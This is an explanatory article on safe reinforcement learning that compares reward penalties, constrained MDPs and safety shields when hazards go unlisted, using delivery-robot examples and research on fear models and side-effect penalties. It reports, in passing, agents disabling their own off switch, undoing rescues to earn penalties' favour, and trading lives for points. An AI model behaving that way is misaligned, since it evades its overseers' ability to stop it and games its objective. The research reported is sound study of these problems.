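# Constrained reinforcement learning, safety shields and reward penalties when a hazard was not anticipated

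## The three methods and the ways a hazard can be missing from them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot or the program that steers it, learns to act by trial and error. After each action the agent receives a number called the reward, and it learns to act in ways that increase its total reward. The reward usually measures progress on a task, such as delivering a parcel, winning a game or keeping a network running. An agent can earn a high total while hurting people or breaking things, because harm does not affect the total unless a designer has made it do so.

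Designers have three common ways to keep an agent from causing harm. They can subtract a penalty from the reward when something harmful happens. They can measure harm with a second signal and limit its total. Or they can place a component between the agent and the world that stops unsafe actions before they run. All three depend on something a person wrote down or a sensor measured. How well they handle the harms designers listed is therefore a separate question from what they do about a harm that was never listed.

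### States, rewards, costs and specifications

Researchers usually describe the agent's situation as a Markov decision process, or MDP. For a delivery robot in a shopping centre, the state might include its position, its speed and the condition of the floor under its wheels. The robot takes an action, such as turning or speeding up, then receives a reward and enters a new state. The new state depends partly on chance, since the same action on the same floor may or may not end in a skid. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) formally defines an MDP as a set of states with one starting state, a set of actions, a function that gives the probability of each next state, and a function that gives the reward for each move.

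The Markov assumption is that the current state and action contain everything from the past that is relevant to what happens next. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) treats this as an assumption about how the designers chose the state. For example, if a robot's state includes a camera image but no speed, the same image can precede different outcomes.

A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions from what it observes. To compare policies, one adds up the rewards each of them earns, usually with a discount on later ones. The discounted return is

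r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.5, rewards of 2, 0 and 5 give a return of 2 + 0 + 1.25, or 3.25. A γ near 1 gives distant rewards almost their full weight, and a γ of 0 leaves only the next reward. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected return, meaning the highest average over everything chance might do.

A cost function is a signal, separate from reward, that measures listed harms. It might give 1 each time the robot slips and 0 otherwise. Its total over a trip is calculated in the same way as the return.

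A safety specification is a formal statement of what must never happen. Alshiekh and colleagues give two examples: the level in a water tank should never fall below one litre, and a valve, once open, should stay open for at least three seconds. These are *safety* specifications in the technical sense because any run that breaks one does so at a definite moment, after which nothing can repair the breach. Engineers often write them in temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always" and "next" to ordinary true-or-false logic. For the delivery robot, a rule might be "always, if the floor is wet, the robot is moving slowly."

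Such a rule is built from a fixed set of true-or-false propositions, here "the floor is wet" and "the robot is moving slowly". Checking a run against the rule uses only whether these propositions are true or false during the run. A rule with no proposition for broken glass therefore gives the same result whether or not any glass breaks.

### Where each method enters the loop

A reward penalty changes the reward returned to the agent. When a detector registers harm, the training system subtracts an amount scaled by a penalty weight. Bista's example is a drone network whose reward is service quality minus weighted terms for energy use, collisions and rule violations. The agent still tries to maximize the total of a single number, so it can accept harm in exchange for other reward. Bista points out that an agent facing a penalty of 100 for a collision may still choose to collide if it expects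 to gain more than 100 by doing so.

A constrained MDP, or CMDP, keeps reward and cost separate. The environment returns both at every step, and the learner looks for the policy with the highest expected return among those whose expected total cost stays within a budget, d. Designers have to decide how much slipping to tolerate, which is often easier than deciding how many points of reward a slip is worth. The usual training method still places a weight on cost, called a Lagrange multiplier, but adjusts it automatically. The budget limits the average cost, so a policy can meet it and still exceed d on some trips. The constraint also shapes what the agent learns, but does not by itself block any particular action.

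A shield intercepts the agent's actions, and Alshiekh and colleagues describe two places to put it. It can stand before the agent and provide a list of safe actions to choose from, or it can stand after the agent and replace unsafe choices with a fallback action. Engineers compute the shield in advance from the safety specification and a simplified model of the environment, and it works both during and after training. Shields belong to a wider class called action filters, some of which suit robots with continuous controls. One design goal is minimum interference, which means the shield should forbid an action only if it could endanger safety as the specification defines it. This goal is sensible, but it means the shield is supposed to let through actions whose only harm is of a kind the specification doesn't cover.

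### Three ways to miss a hazard

People call a hazard unforeseen in quite different situations, and the remedies differ too.

The simplest case is an omitted hazard, which no term in the reward, cost function or safety specification measures. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) gives the example of a self-driving car whose designers carefully tested that it yields to pedestrians and obeys traffic rules. The car may still drive through a puddle at full speed and soak people on the pavement. If the objective is travel time, a correctly working car will do this because driving fast through puddles is the best policy. A penalty for hitting pedestrians would not apply, a collision cost would stay at zero, and a shield built from the traffic rules would not intervene.

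More careful designers could probably have listed the puddle. Saisubramanian and colleagues accept that developers can anticipate some side effects, but think it infeasible to anticipate them all. Developers deploy systems in places unlike the ones where they tested them, and people differ in which side effects they mind. In one of the article's examples, a robot vacuum cleaner in South Korea mistook the hair of a woman sleeping on the floor for dust and locked onto it. The problem emerged only once the product reached homes in Asia.

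Better sensors alone do not solve this. A robot's camera may record a scratch the robot has just left on a wall, but the recording will not change the robot's behavior if nothing in its objective marks scratches as bad.

A mismodelled hazard is on the list, but the system has its causes or probabilities wrong, either from the start or because the world has changed. For example, the cleaners in the shopping centre may switch to a new floor polish. Slips are still recorded and still count against the robot, so a robot that is still learning can adjust, but one that relies on old data about where it slips will choose badly. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, survey the safety of world models, which are learned predictors of what will follow from each action. They note that a model's good fit to past experience is no direct evidence of its accuracy under changed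 conditions. Planning can make matters worse, because a planner compares many actions and picks the one with the best forecast. When forecasts contain errors, this favours actions whose dangers the model has underestimated.

Shields can have the same fault in their model of the environment. Alshiekh and colleagues describe a car that is heading for a cliff and has to brake long before the edge. The rule is "never go over the cliff", and the shield uses its model to work out where braking must start. The formal guarantee assumes that the model allows for everything the real environment can do. If the road is icier than the model allows for, the shield can act too late even though its rule is correct.

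Finally, sensors can fail to detect a hazard that is on the list and whose dynamics are well understood. On 22 March 2026, a Serve Robotics delivery robot went through the glass of a bus shelter in Chicago, and two days later a Coco Robotics robot hit another shelter. According to GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from ‘edge cases,’ scientists say* (2026), Serve's chief executive said that three internal sensors had failed at the same moment. Coco blamed dull light that made the glass hard to detect and a remote operator who chose to steer through the shelter. Vijay Kumar, dean of engineering at the University of Pennsylvania, said that winter dirt makes shelter glass easier for a robot to detect, and that a rainstorm can make it transparent again.

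I would not want to lean too hard on the classification here.

Serve responded by slowing its robots near bus shelters, which relies on the shelters' known locations and does not require the robot to see the glass. Serve thus narrowed a gap in sensing by adding to what its designers had written down. Kumar compared the problem to "edge cases", situations that developers and simulators have not yet modelled. But the designers of any pavement robot surely list solid objects as something to avoid, and both companies described poor detection as the central problem. The first crash also came after a long clean record. In CBS News' *Delivery robot goes viral after crashing into West Town bus shelter*, Serve cited hundreds of thousands of deliveries since 2025 without a serious incident. Although such a record is good evidence about the conditions the robots had met, it is weak evidence about how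 they would handle glass they could not detect.

A crash in Tallinn on 26 October 2026 is a clearer case, if the operator's account is right. Daily Baltic's *Delivery robot collision injures up to nine bus passengers* (2026) reports that a delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing against a red light, and a bus driver braked so sharply that standing passengers fell. The operator, Starship Technologies, attributed the error to night-time lighting, an illuminated advertisement and the alignment of the signals, according to The Machine Record's *A Starship Technologies delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing*. Alshiekh and colleagues suggest never jumping a red light as a rule for a safety specification. A shield with that rule would still have let the robot cross if it had received the same misreading of the signal.

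An agent can also lose information about a hazard after its sensors have picked it up. Many agents compress their observations into a smaller internal state. Wang and colleagues warn that this state may keep enough information to predict reward but drop what is needed to predict a hazard.

### Specification errors and prediction errors

Wang and colleagues divide these cases into specification errors and prediction errors, a distinction that matters for how engineers test a system. A specification error occurs when no reward term, cost or constraint in the system's standards for judging plans covers the hazard. A prediction error occurs when the standards cover the hazard, but the system forecasts the wrong state or cost and so underestimates the danger. Mismodelled hazards produce prediction errors, as do many sensing failures, because even an accurate model of the world gives a wrong forecast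 from a wrong starting point.

The two errors need different repairs. More data about slipping will improve a robot's slip forecasts, but it won't help with breakage if no signal measures it. Engineers can address that by adding breakage to the cost function, though this won't correct a slip forecast that is ten times too low. Engineers who confuse the two errors may retrain a predictor that was working well, or trust a bad one because the list of hazards looks complete.

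A test for one error also reveals little about the other. Suppose engineers send the delivery robot on a thousand trips and find that the slip cost it predicted exactly matches the slip cost they measured. The comparison doesn't include breakage, so the figures would match even if the robot had broken something on every trip. Similarly, reviewers can confirm that slipping is on the hazard list, but they can't learn from the list whether the robot's estimate of the chance of slipping is right.

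Simulation is of limited help with unanticipated hazards. A simulator assigns costs according to the cost function its designers gave it, so a simulated run with zero cost may still include harms that the function omits. Wang and colleagues make the same logical point about published results. They discuss CAP, SafeDreamer and CASE, three lines of work on learning under safety costs with a world model, and observe that the experiments measure safety under the costs their designers specified. None of the experiments shows that those costs cover every harm a deployed system might cause.

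Accidents are harder to sort than tests because a collision looks the same from outside whichever error caused it. Telling the errors apart requires records of what the sensors delivered, what the model predicted and which cost terms were in force. Wang and colleagues find that studies of real systems often lack such records. Most of what the public knows about the Chicago and Tallinn crashes comes from the companies' own statements.

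### An example with three routes

In an invented example for comparing the methods, a delivery robot can reach its destination by three routes. Route A crosses a wet floor, and slipping is on the designers' list of hazards. Route B passes a glass display that a shop put up after the designers finished the list, so breaking glass is not on it. Route C is a long, mostly empty corridor.

| Route | Task return | Listed slip cost | Omitted breakage |
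|---|---|---|---|
| A (wet floor) | 10 | 1.0 | 0 |
| B (past the new glass display) | 9 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| C (long corridor) | 6 | 0.1 | 0 |

Each figure is an expected total for one trip. The task return counts only the delivery and excludes any safety term. The cost budget is 0.2 for methods that use one. The last column is only for the reader and is not part of the robot's reward, cost or specification.

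Without a safety term, the robot chooses its route using only the task returns. It takes route A, where it often slips but breaks nothing.

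## Reward penalties and learned aversion

With a reward penalty, the agent trains on an adjusted reward:

r′ = r − w × c

Here r is the task reward for one step, c is the harm a detector registers during that step, and w is the penalty weight. If a slip counts as 1 and the weight is 5, the agent receives only the total, −3, for a step that earns 2 points and ends in a slip.

### How a penalty reaches earlier decisions

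A penalty arrives along with the harm, usually too late for the agent to do anything about it. It prevents the next accident only if it also lowers the value of the choices that led there. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the discounted return that follows from taking action a in state s and choosing well afterwards. After each step it corrects that estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r′ + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

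The new state is s′, and the maximum runs over the actions available there. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far one experience moves the estimate.

Suppose the delivery robot passes points 1, 2 and 3 in a passage with no side exits and slips just after point 3, at a penalty of 5. Let the task reward be zero, γ be 1, α be 0.5 and every estimate start at zero. On the first trip, the estimate for point 3 drops to −2.5, halfway to −5. Points 1 and 2 stay at zero because the robot updated them before it slipped. On the second trip, point 2 drops to −1.25 and point 3 to −3.75. Point 1 first changes on the third trip, to −0.625. After many trips, all three estimates settle near −5, which gives a robot at the entrance a reason to take another route.

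The maximum limits how far back the penalty spreads. If point 2 had a side exit worth zero, the best action there would still be worth zero, and the estimate for point 1 would never drop. Leaving it unchanged is reasonable as long as the robot reliably takes the exit.

### Why potential-based shaping does not deter

Designers also add to rewards in order to speed up learning, by giving the agent hints along the way. Researchers call this reward shaping, and one form of it can look like a penalty while leaving the agent's final behaviour alone. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed that designers can give every state an arbitrary number, its potential Φ, and add

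F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for each move without changing which policy is best.

Suppose the designers try to warn the robot about the glass display this way, giving the floor beside it a potential of −5 and everywhere else zero, with γ at 1. The robot loses 5 points on reaching the display and regains them on leaving, so route B still returns 9. Other potentials cancel too, because over a whole trip each intermediate potential is added once and subtracted once, leaving only the first and last. Every route has the same first potential, since they all start from the same place. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) states that the final states must have a potential of zero in tasks of finite length. The guarantee holds whether or not the potential is accurate, so even a correct warning has no lasting effect on which route the robot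 prefers.

Shaping rewards with a potential Φ affects early learning. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2011) proves that a Q-learner shaped this way makes the same updates as an unshaped learner that starts with Φ(s) added to its estimates. A low potential near the display therefore has the same effect as making the robot's initial estimates there pessimistic. This may delay its first visit, but if the task reward favours going past the glass, a robot that keeps exploring will correct those estimates and take that route.

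Ng and colleagues also proved conversely that, without further assumptions about the MDP, any reward change other than potential-based shaping or rescaling can make a policy optimal that was not optimal for the original task. Designers who only want faster learning have to guard against this, but a safety penalty is meant to change which policy is optimal. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reviews techniques that convert other bonuses into potential-based form to preserve the original optimum. Converting a hazard penalty this way would remove its lasting effect.

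### Penalising slips and penalising damage

All three routes depend heavily on what c measures. A damage signal measures harm directly, such as contact force or breakage, so it doesn't need a list of causes. The table below includes two penalties, each with a weight of 5. One applies only to slips, and the other applies to both slips and breakage.

| Route | Task return | Return with slip penalty | Return with damage penalty |
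|---|---|---|---|
| A (wet floor) | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| B (past the new glass display) | 9 | 8.5 | 3.5 |
| C (long corridor) | 6 | 5.5 | 5.5 |

The slip penalty moves the robot from route A, where it broke nothing, to route B, where it breaks glass on an average trip. This is displacement, in which avoiding a listed hazard leads the agent to one that was omitted. Designers who tracked only slips would see them fall by 90% and conclude that the penalty was working.

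Raising the weight on slips does not make the robot choose route C. Routes B and C are penalized equally for slips, so B stays 3 points ahead of C at any weight. A weight above about 1.1 moves the robot off route A. A penalty on all damage does send the robot to C if its weight exceeds about 4.4. Below that, route A's extra task return outweighs the penalty for its slips.

Robots can measure some kinds of damage directly. *Learning Gentle Object Manipulation with Curiosity-Driven Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes training a real robot hand on two tasks, pressing a block and pressing a fragile block, each with more than 5 newtons of force, while a penalty discouraged hard impacts. The researchers compared several reward designs, with three training runs of each. The hand learned both tasks effectively with only one design, which combined the task reward and the impact penalty with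 a bonus for penalties the agent had predicted badly. It did not learn both with the impact penalty and no such bonus. Apparently, an agent that must touch things to learn about them can need some encouragement to keep doing so once contact can be penalized.

A damage signal still covers only what its sensors detect. The 2019 work covers only impact, described in its discussion as one aspect of being gentle. Force sensors on the self-driving car from the previous section would detect a collision, but not that the car had soaked a pedestrian. Penalties on any change to the surroundings cover more kinds of harm, but they have their own difficulties.

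### What the first encounter costs

The returns in the table describe a robot that has finished learning. Suppose instead that the robot still values route B at 8.5, which it learned under the slip penalty, when engineers switch on the damage penalty. Its learning rate is 0.5, and each crossing yields the average return of 3.5. The first crossing lowers the estimate to 6.0. This is still above the 5.5 of route C, so the robot goes past the display again. The second crossing lowers the estimate to 4.75, so the robot changes to route C after two harmful crossings.

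At a learning rate of 0.1, the robot would make nine crossings before it learned to avoid the hazard. At a rate of 1 it would make only one, but then a single unusual trip could erase everything it had learned about a route. No learning rate reduces the number to zero, because the robot receives the penalty only by crossing.

Maass (2026), in *Nociception as a Control Primitive*, proved a related result for slow wear. Each simulated agent lives one working life in a single body, and bodies differ in how fast they wear. An agent's ability to distinguish two possible levels of wear resistance grows only in proportion to the wear its body has already suffered, so it can learn how fragile it is only by taking damage.

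### Pain signals in a simulated robot arm

Nociception is the detection of actual or potential damage to a body. In robots it mostly triggers reflexes. *Design and Human Evaluation of Tactile Withdrawal Reflexes* (2026), for instance, describes a skin-covered arm that pulls back when something touches it, then returns to its earlier position and resumes its task. Such a reflex needs no list of dangerous objects, but it does not change the robot's policy, so the same movement can lead to the same contact again.

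Navarro-Guerrero, Lowe and Wermter (2017), in *Improving Robot Motor Learning with Negatively Valenced Reinforcement Signals*, tested whether nociception, the sensing of potential damage, could drive learning. They simulated one arm of a NAO, a small humanoid robot, with a shoulder joint and an elbow joint. The arm earned a reward for bringing its hand within 10 millimetres of a target. The nociceptive signal depended on how close a joint was to its mechanical limits. It was zero over most of the joint's range, jumped to about 0.6 in the outer tenth at either end, and rose to 1 at the limit.

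The researchers compared an arm that learned from reward alone with three others. One received the signal as a punishment subtracted from its reward, one as an extra observation that did not affect reward, and one as both. An automated search tuned the settings for each condition, optimizing only for reaching accuracy. In the two conditions with punishment, it set the maximum punishment at 0.1, compared with a reward of 10.

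The damage scores below add up the signals from both joints over an attempt of at most ten steps, so the highest possible score after training is 20. The last column sums the scores from tests throughout training.

| Condition | Final reaching error (mm) | Potential damage after training | Potential damage summed over training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only | 39 | 3.9 | 95 |
| Reward and punishment | 36 | 4.9 | 143 |
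| Reward and observation | 27 | 3.1 | 92 |
| Reward, punishment and observation | 35 | 4.7 | 121 |

Punishment raised the total potential for damage during training by half, a statistically significant difference. After training, none of the three arms differed significantly from the reward-only arm in damage or reaching error, although the observing arm scored significantly lower on damage than the punished one. The observing arm's reward did not favour staying away from the limits, so its lower score, if real, is probably a by-product of better reaching.

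Navarro-Guerrero and colleagues suspect that combining reward and punishment into one number causes the problem. A reward of 100 with a punishment of 90 gives 10, the same as a small reward with no harm. Their learning algorithm may also have contributed. The part that chooses actions updates only when an outcome is better than expected, so punishment doesn't directly make an action less likely. Algorithms that also update when an outcome is worse than expected might learn better from punishment.

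In a follow-up, *The effects on adaptive behaviour of negatively valenced signals in reinforcement learning*, the same team (Navarro-Guerrero, Lowe and Wermter) tried other punishment functions. A function that grew smoothly towards the joint limit gave the lowest damage score after training, 1.7, though the team reports no significant differences from reward alone at that stage. During training, the same function produced a total potential damage score of 136, against 95 for reward alone. Only an all-or-nothing punishment, applied at the very limit, produced a slightly lower training total than reward alone, at 91.

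These experiments are good evidence of how a particular algorithm handles a damage signal, but they provide little evidence about unanticipated hazards, because the designers knew the joint limits and built the signal around them.

### Intrinsic fear and its successors

An agent that has learned to avoid a hazard may forget to do so. In *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (2016), Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues studied this in deep Q-networks, which estimate Q-values with a neural network trained on a store of recent experiences. As the agent improves, accidents become rare and old ones drop out of the store. The network's estimates near the hazard then drift, and the agent returns to the hazard. A larger penalty does not solve this, because the penalty disappears along with the experiences that contained it.

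Their simplest test was a game in which a player on a hill earns more the higher it stands but dies if it steps over the top. The network soon learned to keep back from the edge, but after further training it always walked uphill.

Lipton and colleagues added a second network, the fear model. Whenever a catastrophe occurs, the system copies the last few states before it into a permanent store of danger states and the episode's earlier states into a store of safe ones. The fear model trains on equal numbers from both to predict F(s), the probability that state s will soon lead to catastrophe. The value update then subtracts λF(s′) from its target, where λ, the fear factor, is the penalty weight. This applies the penalty as the agent approaches a catastrophe, before the harm occurs.

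On the hill, every agent with a fear model stopped dying within 14 runs. In a pole-balancing task, the results depended on how many steps before a fall counted as dangerous. With a window of five steps, some agents still failed often because it was already too late to save the pole, so the researchers widened the window to 20. Agents with a fear model also scored higher on three Atari games, where each lost life counted as a catastrophe, but in the submarine game Seaquest they lost lives about as often as before. Lipton and colleagues suggest that these agents may have been trading lives for points, which a finite penalty always allows.

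They also proved that fear need not reduce reward much. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the best policy enters danger states with probability at most ε, an agent with an accurate fear model loses at most λε in average reward. The result assumes that good policies rarely need to go near danger. That assumption fails for a delivery robot whose only doorway is beside a glass display.

Lipton and colleagues say the system needs little prior knowledge, only the ability to recognise a catastrophe after it has happened. In a game, losing a life signals the catastrophe. In the shopping centre, there must be some way to detect that glass has broken, or the fear model will never receive its first example of danger.

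Later methods set the size of the penalty automatically. *ROSARL* (2023) describes agents that estimate during learning how large the penalty for unsafe states must be. *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving* (2026) caps a driving agent's average predicted fear and adjusts the penalty weight to enforce the cap, as constrained methods do.

Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning*, tried to teach an agent to avoid a hazard without a first accident. In their simulation, stepping off the pavement into the road ends the episode without any negative reward. Before training, they showed a memory network 38 short image sequences of an agent approaching the road and 38 of harmless movement. During training, the agent received a penalty whenever the similarity between its recent views and the dangerous sequences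 passed a threshold.

Episodes, which could last up to 150 steps, averaged 115 without fear, 129 with a low fear threshold and 135 with a medium one, which suggests that the fear kept agents out of the road longer. But the agents hardly ever reached the goal. Their average task reward was at most 0.001 in every fear condition, compared with 0.769 for an earlier method that had an optimal policy to copy. The agents learned the fear from examples made by people who already knew that the road was the danger.

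### Whether learned aversion copes better with novelty

Learned aversion has an advantage over a fixed list of hazards because a damage signal can respond to a cause that no designer thought of. But it protects better against repeated harms than against new ones, and even then the agent must be able to connect the harm with something it observes. When the delivery robot in Chicago went through a bus shelter, a contact sensor could have registered the crash. If the robot's other sensors gave the same readings for glass and open pavement, a penalty could not have taught it to tell them apart. At best, the robot might have learned to avoid that location.

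The first encounter must also be survivable, both for the agent and for anyone else it could harm. In one of Maass's simulations, each machine in a fleet has one kind of work it cannot tolerate, which only an incident can reveal. A machine is written off after its third incident. Agents that trained with a damage signal and a memory lost 15% of their machines, compared with 55% without the signal and 53% without the memory. With the algorithm's default level of random exploration, the median loss was 38% even with both. Had the first incident been fatal, neither the signal nor the memory could have helped. A robot whose first mistake injures a pedestrian is in a similar position, even if the robot itself suffers little damage.

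The agent has to change after it encounters the hazard. Many systems stop updating their policy before deployment, so a new penalty has no effect on them unless it is recorded in some form of memory. Maass's agents have fixed policies but keep a record of how badly each activity affected them. In his main simulation, 2,000 floor layers, whose knees differ, choose each year how to divide their time among eight kinds of work while keeping the felt load under a ceiling.

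| Simulated worker | Average age at which the work ends | Career output |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the signal | 55.2 | 33.7 |
| Feels the load but does not retain it | 56.2 | 34.3 |
| Feels and remembers | 59.6 | 36.1 |
| Spares the knee from the first day | 61.5 | 34.4 |

Workers who felt the load but did not remember it went back to heavy work 6.6 times in a career, because the signal faded whenever they stopped, while those who remembered it never went back. Workers who knew from the start which work was gentle still had the longest careers, but they produced somewhat less than those who learned from the signal.

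Maass also proved that displacement can happen when an agent receives a damage signal. If the agent assumes that untried activities do no damage, then once its limit binds, it will switch to the highest-reward activity it has not yet tried, however harmful that activity is. Memory corrects this assumption one activity at a time. An agent that knows what causes the damage may not need to learn this way. A simulated care robot could calculate the load of every activity from its motor signals. With the damage signal but no memory, it served 323 months instead of 51, and adding a memory shortened its service by 34 months.

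The penalty weight must also fall within a workable range, which is wide for the three routes. The weight must be above 4.4 to move the robot off the wet floor. Above 60, even the safe corridor has a negative return, so a robot that can get zero by staying put will make no deliveries. Designers facing an unfamiliar hazard do not know these limits in advance. Maass found that when an agent can adjust its mix of activities continuously, only one setting of the felt signal gives the best balance. A weaker signal provides too little protection, and a stronger one reduces useful work.

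Too much aversion can also fail to make an agent cautious. Sanchez and colleagues also tested an older kind of fear signal that responds to single images and never fully switches off. Under this constant penalty, average episode length fell from 115 steps to 61. The agent could stop the penalty only by ending the episode, and walking into the road was the quickest way to do that.

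## Penalties that do not name particular hazards

A damage signal works only where a sensor can detect the damage. Researchers have tried two ways around this. One is to penalise the agent for any change it makes to its surroundings. The other is to have the agent treat its reward as uncertain in situations its designers did not consider when they wrote the reward.

### Choosing a baseline

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, split a side-effect penalty into two design choices. Designers pick a baseline state, which is the state of the world they use for comparison, and a measure of how far the actual state deviates from it. The agent then receives

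r(s, a) − β × d(s′; b)

where s′ is the state that follows the action, b is the baseline state, d is the deviation and β is the penalty weight. The balance between reward and penalty has to separate intended effects from side effects. A robot cook must break eggs to make an omelette, and the reward for the omelette should outweigh the penalty. A robot that breaks a vase to save a few seconds gains too little to cover it.

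The obvious baseline is the agent's starting state. It works well when the agent is the only thing that changes the world. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' simulations, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer while the agent walks to a goal nearby. Once the customer eats the sushi, nothing can restore the starting state. Under two of the three deviation measures they tried, the agent took the dish off the belt to prevent this. They call this behaviour interference.

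Comparing with a world in which the agent never acted removes that incentive, because the customer eats the sushi in that world too, but it creates another problem. In a second simulation, the agent earns a reward for lifting a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. The vase would have broken if the agent had never acted, so an intact vase counts as a deviation. Under several versions of the penalty, the agent lifted the vase off, collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt to break.

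The team's preferred baseline, stepwise inaction, is the state that would have followed if the agent had skipped only its latest action. The agent is penalized once for each effect and gains nothing by reversing it later. Comparing only the current states would miss delayed harm, because a vase that the agent has just put on a conveyor belt is still intact. The method therefore forecasts what would happen with and without the latest action, assuming the agent then does nothing, and compares the two forecasts.

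*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) later described a case that this baseline handles badly. An agent opens a door to leave a house, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the agent shuts the door again. The agent is penalized for the predicted breakage when it opens the door. From then on, a broken vase is the default outcome, so the agent gets no reward for shutting the door. The paper recommends running the baseline from the start of the episode, which gives the agent a reason to shut the door but can bring back the incentive to break a rescued vase. The agent undoes its own effect in both cases. The cases differ in which outcome people want, and the baseline contains no information about that.

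Doing nothing can also be a poor standard of safety. If a self-driving car on a winding road does nothing, it crashes. A penalty measured against that crash adds nothing for spilling a passenger's coffee.

### Relative reachability

The simplest deviation measure is whether the agent can still get back to the baseline state. It reaches its maximum after any irreversible change, so breaking a hundred vases costs no more than breaking one. Relative reachability instead measures how many states the agent can no longer reach:

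d(s; b) = (1/|S|) Σ max(R(b; x) − R(s; x), 0)

The sum runs over every state x in the set of states S. R(s; x) is the reachability of x from s, which is 1 if the agent can certainly get there and 0 if it cannot. A discounted version gives lower values to states that take longer to reach.

In the delivery robot example, the state records only which end of a passage the robot is at and whether the glass display is intact, which gives four states. The robot can reach all four while the glass is intact but only two once the glass has broken, so the reachability penalty for breaking it is 2/4, or 0.5. This penalty is zero for a slip, because all four states remain reachable. The table applies it to the three routes with β = 10, first alone and then together with the slip penalty from the previous section.

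| Route | Task return | With reachability penalty | With reachability and slip penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (wet floor) | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| B (past the new glass display) | 9 | 4 | 3.5 |
| C (long corridor) | 6 | 6 | 5.5 |

With both penalties and any β above 6, the robot takes the safe corridor, even though no one listed glass as a hazard. With the reachability penalty alone, it stays on the wet floor, where slipping does harm but doesn't make any state unreachable.

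The result also depends on what the state records. If it recorded only the robot's position, breaking the glass would incur no penalty. The penalty may also miss the harm when a car soaks a pedestrian, because the pedestrian will dry out. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) points out that related penalties protect the agent's own options. A robot that injures a bystander may still be able to do everything it could do before, in which case these penalties would not register the injury.

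The penalty also shrinks as damage is repeated. If the robot could break each of ten displays separately, the penalty would be 0.5 for the first, 0.25 for the second and about 0.001 for the tenth, because each breakage halves the number of states the robot can still reach. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the states people value, perhaps by learning the weights from human feedback. That could correct the problem, but it would reintroduce some of the human judgement the method was meant to avoid.

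In the team's small grid worlds, relative reachability with the stepwise baseline avoided interference, offsetting and a third fault, pushing a box into a corner from which it could not be retrieved. For each test, though, the researchers tried eight penalty weights between 0.1 and 300 and kept the one that scored best on a hidden measure of the designers' true preferences. The experiments are good evidence that a suitable weight exists, but designers who had not anticipated a hazard would have no such measure to help them choose it. The exact calculation also compares every pair of states, which is impractical outside small worlds.

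### Attainable utility and future tasks

Attainable utility preservation, or AUP, looks at goals instead of states. Designers supply some auxiliary reward functions, which can be random, and the agent learns how well it could do on each. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, define the penalised reward as

r(s, a) − (λ/n) Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

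where ∅ means doing nothing, n is the number of auxiliary rewards, λ is the penalty weight and Qᵢ is the best return the agent could get on auxiliary reward i after the action.

The robot might have two auxiliary goals, one that gives 1 point for reaching the far end of the passage with the display intact and another that gives 1 point for reaching the far end at all. Ignoring discounting, an action that breaks the glass lowers the first goal's value from 1 to 0 and leaves the second's unchanged, an average change of 0.5. If the designers had supplied only the second goal, the penalty would be zero.

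AUP counts gains as well as losses, so a robot that mended a broken display would receive the same 0.5 penalty, whereas relative reachability would not penalise it. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) averages only the losses, which avoids penalising this kind of useful change. But in the 2018 experiments, with the never-acted baseline, agents penalised only for losses disabled their own off switch, while those penalised for any change mostly left it alone. Disabling the switch increases what an agent can achieve, so a penalty on losses does not discourage it.

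The 2020 future-tasks method gives a bonus for the options an agent leaves open:

bonus(s) = β × D(s) × Σ F(i) Vᵢ(s), with Vᵢ(s) = E[γ^Nᵢ]

F(i) is the probability that the next task will be task i, and Nᵢ is the number of steps the agent would need to reach that task's goal. D is 1 in the final state and 1 − γ in earlier states. If the four states in the passage are equally likely goals and delays are ignored, the robot earns β for finishing with the glass intact and 0.5β for finishing with it broken. The difference of 0.5β is the same as under relative reachability.

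This basic version encourages interference, since future tasks involving the sushi are possible only if nobody eats it. Krakovna and colleagues therefore added a reference agent that follows a default policy, such as doing nothing, during the current task. A future task counts only if both agents can reach its goal, and its reward is discounted by the time the slower agent takes. The team proved that in deterministic environments this removes the incentive to interfere. In those environments, it also produces the same incentives as relative reachability.

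### The SafeLife experiments

In 2020, Turner and colleagues tested AUP on SafeLife, a game in which cells on a large grid live or die according to how many living neighbours they have. The agent moves through the grid, creating and destroying cells. The task reward ignores fragile green patterns, so damage to them is an omitted hazard. A side-effect score compares where the green cells are at the end with where they would have been without the agent. A perfect score is 0, and each disturbed pattern adds about 4.

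The researchers compared five agents. Two learned from the task reward alone, one with PPO (a common learning algorithm) and the other with a deep Q-network. The third used AUP with a single auxiliary reward. This agent first acted at random for 100,000 steps while a neural network learned to compress the agent's observations into one number, which became the auxiliary reward. The fourth used AUP with a cruder random auxiliary reward, and the fifth was penalized for every cell that differed from the starting state.

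| Task | AUP's side-effect score as a share of PPO's | AUP's task reward compared with PPO's |
|---|---|---|
| Build cells | 28% | Higher |
| Build cells among more green patterns | 63% | Lower |
| Build cells while others appear at random | 39% | 11% higher |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About equal |

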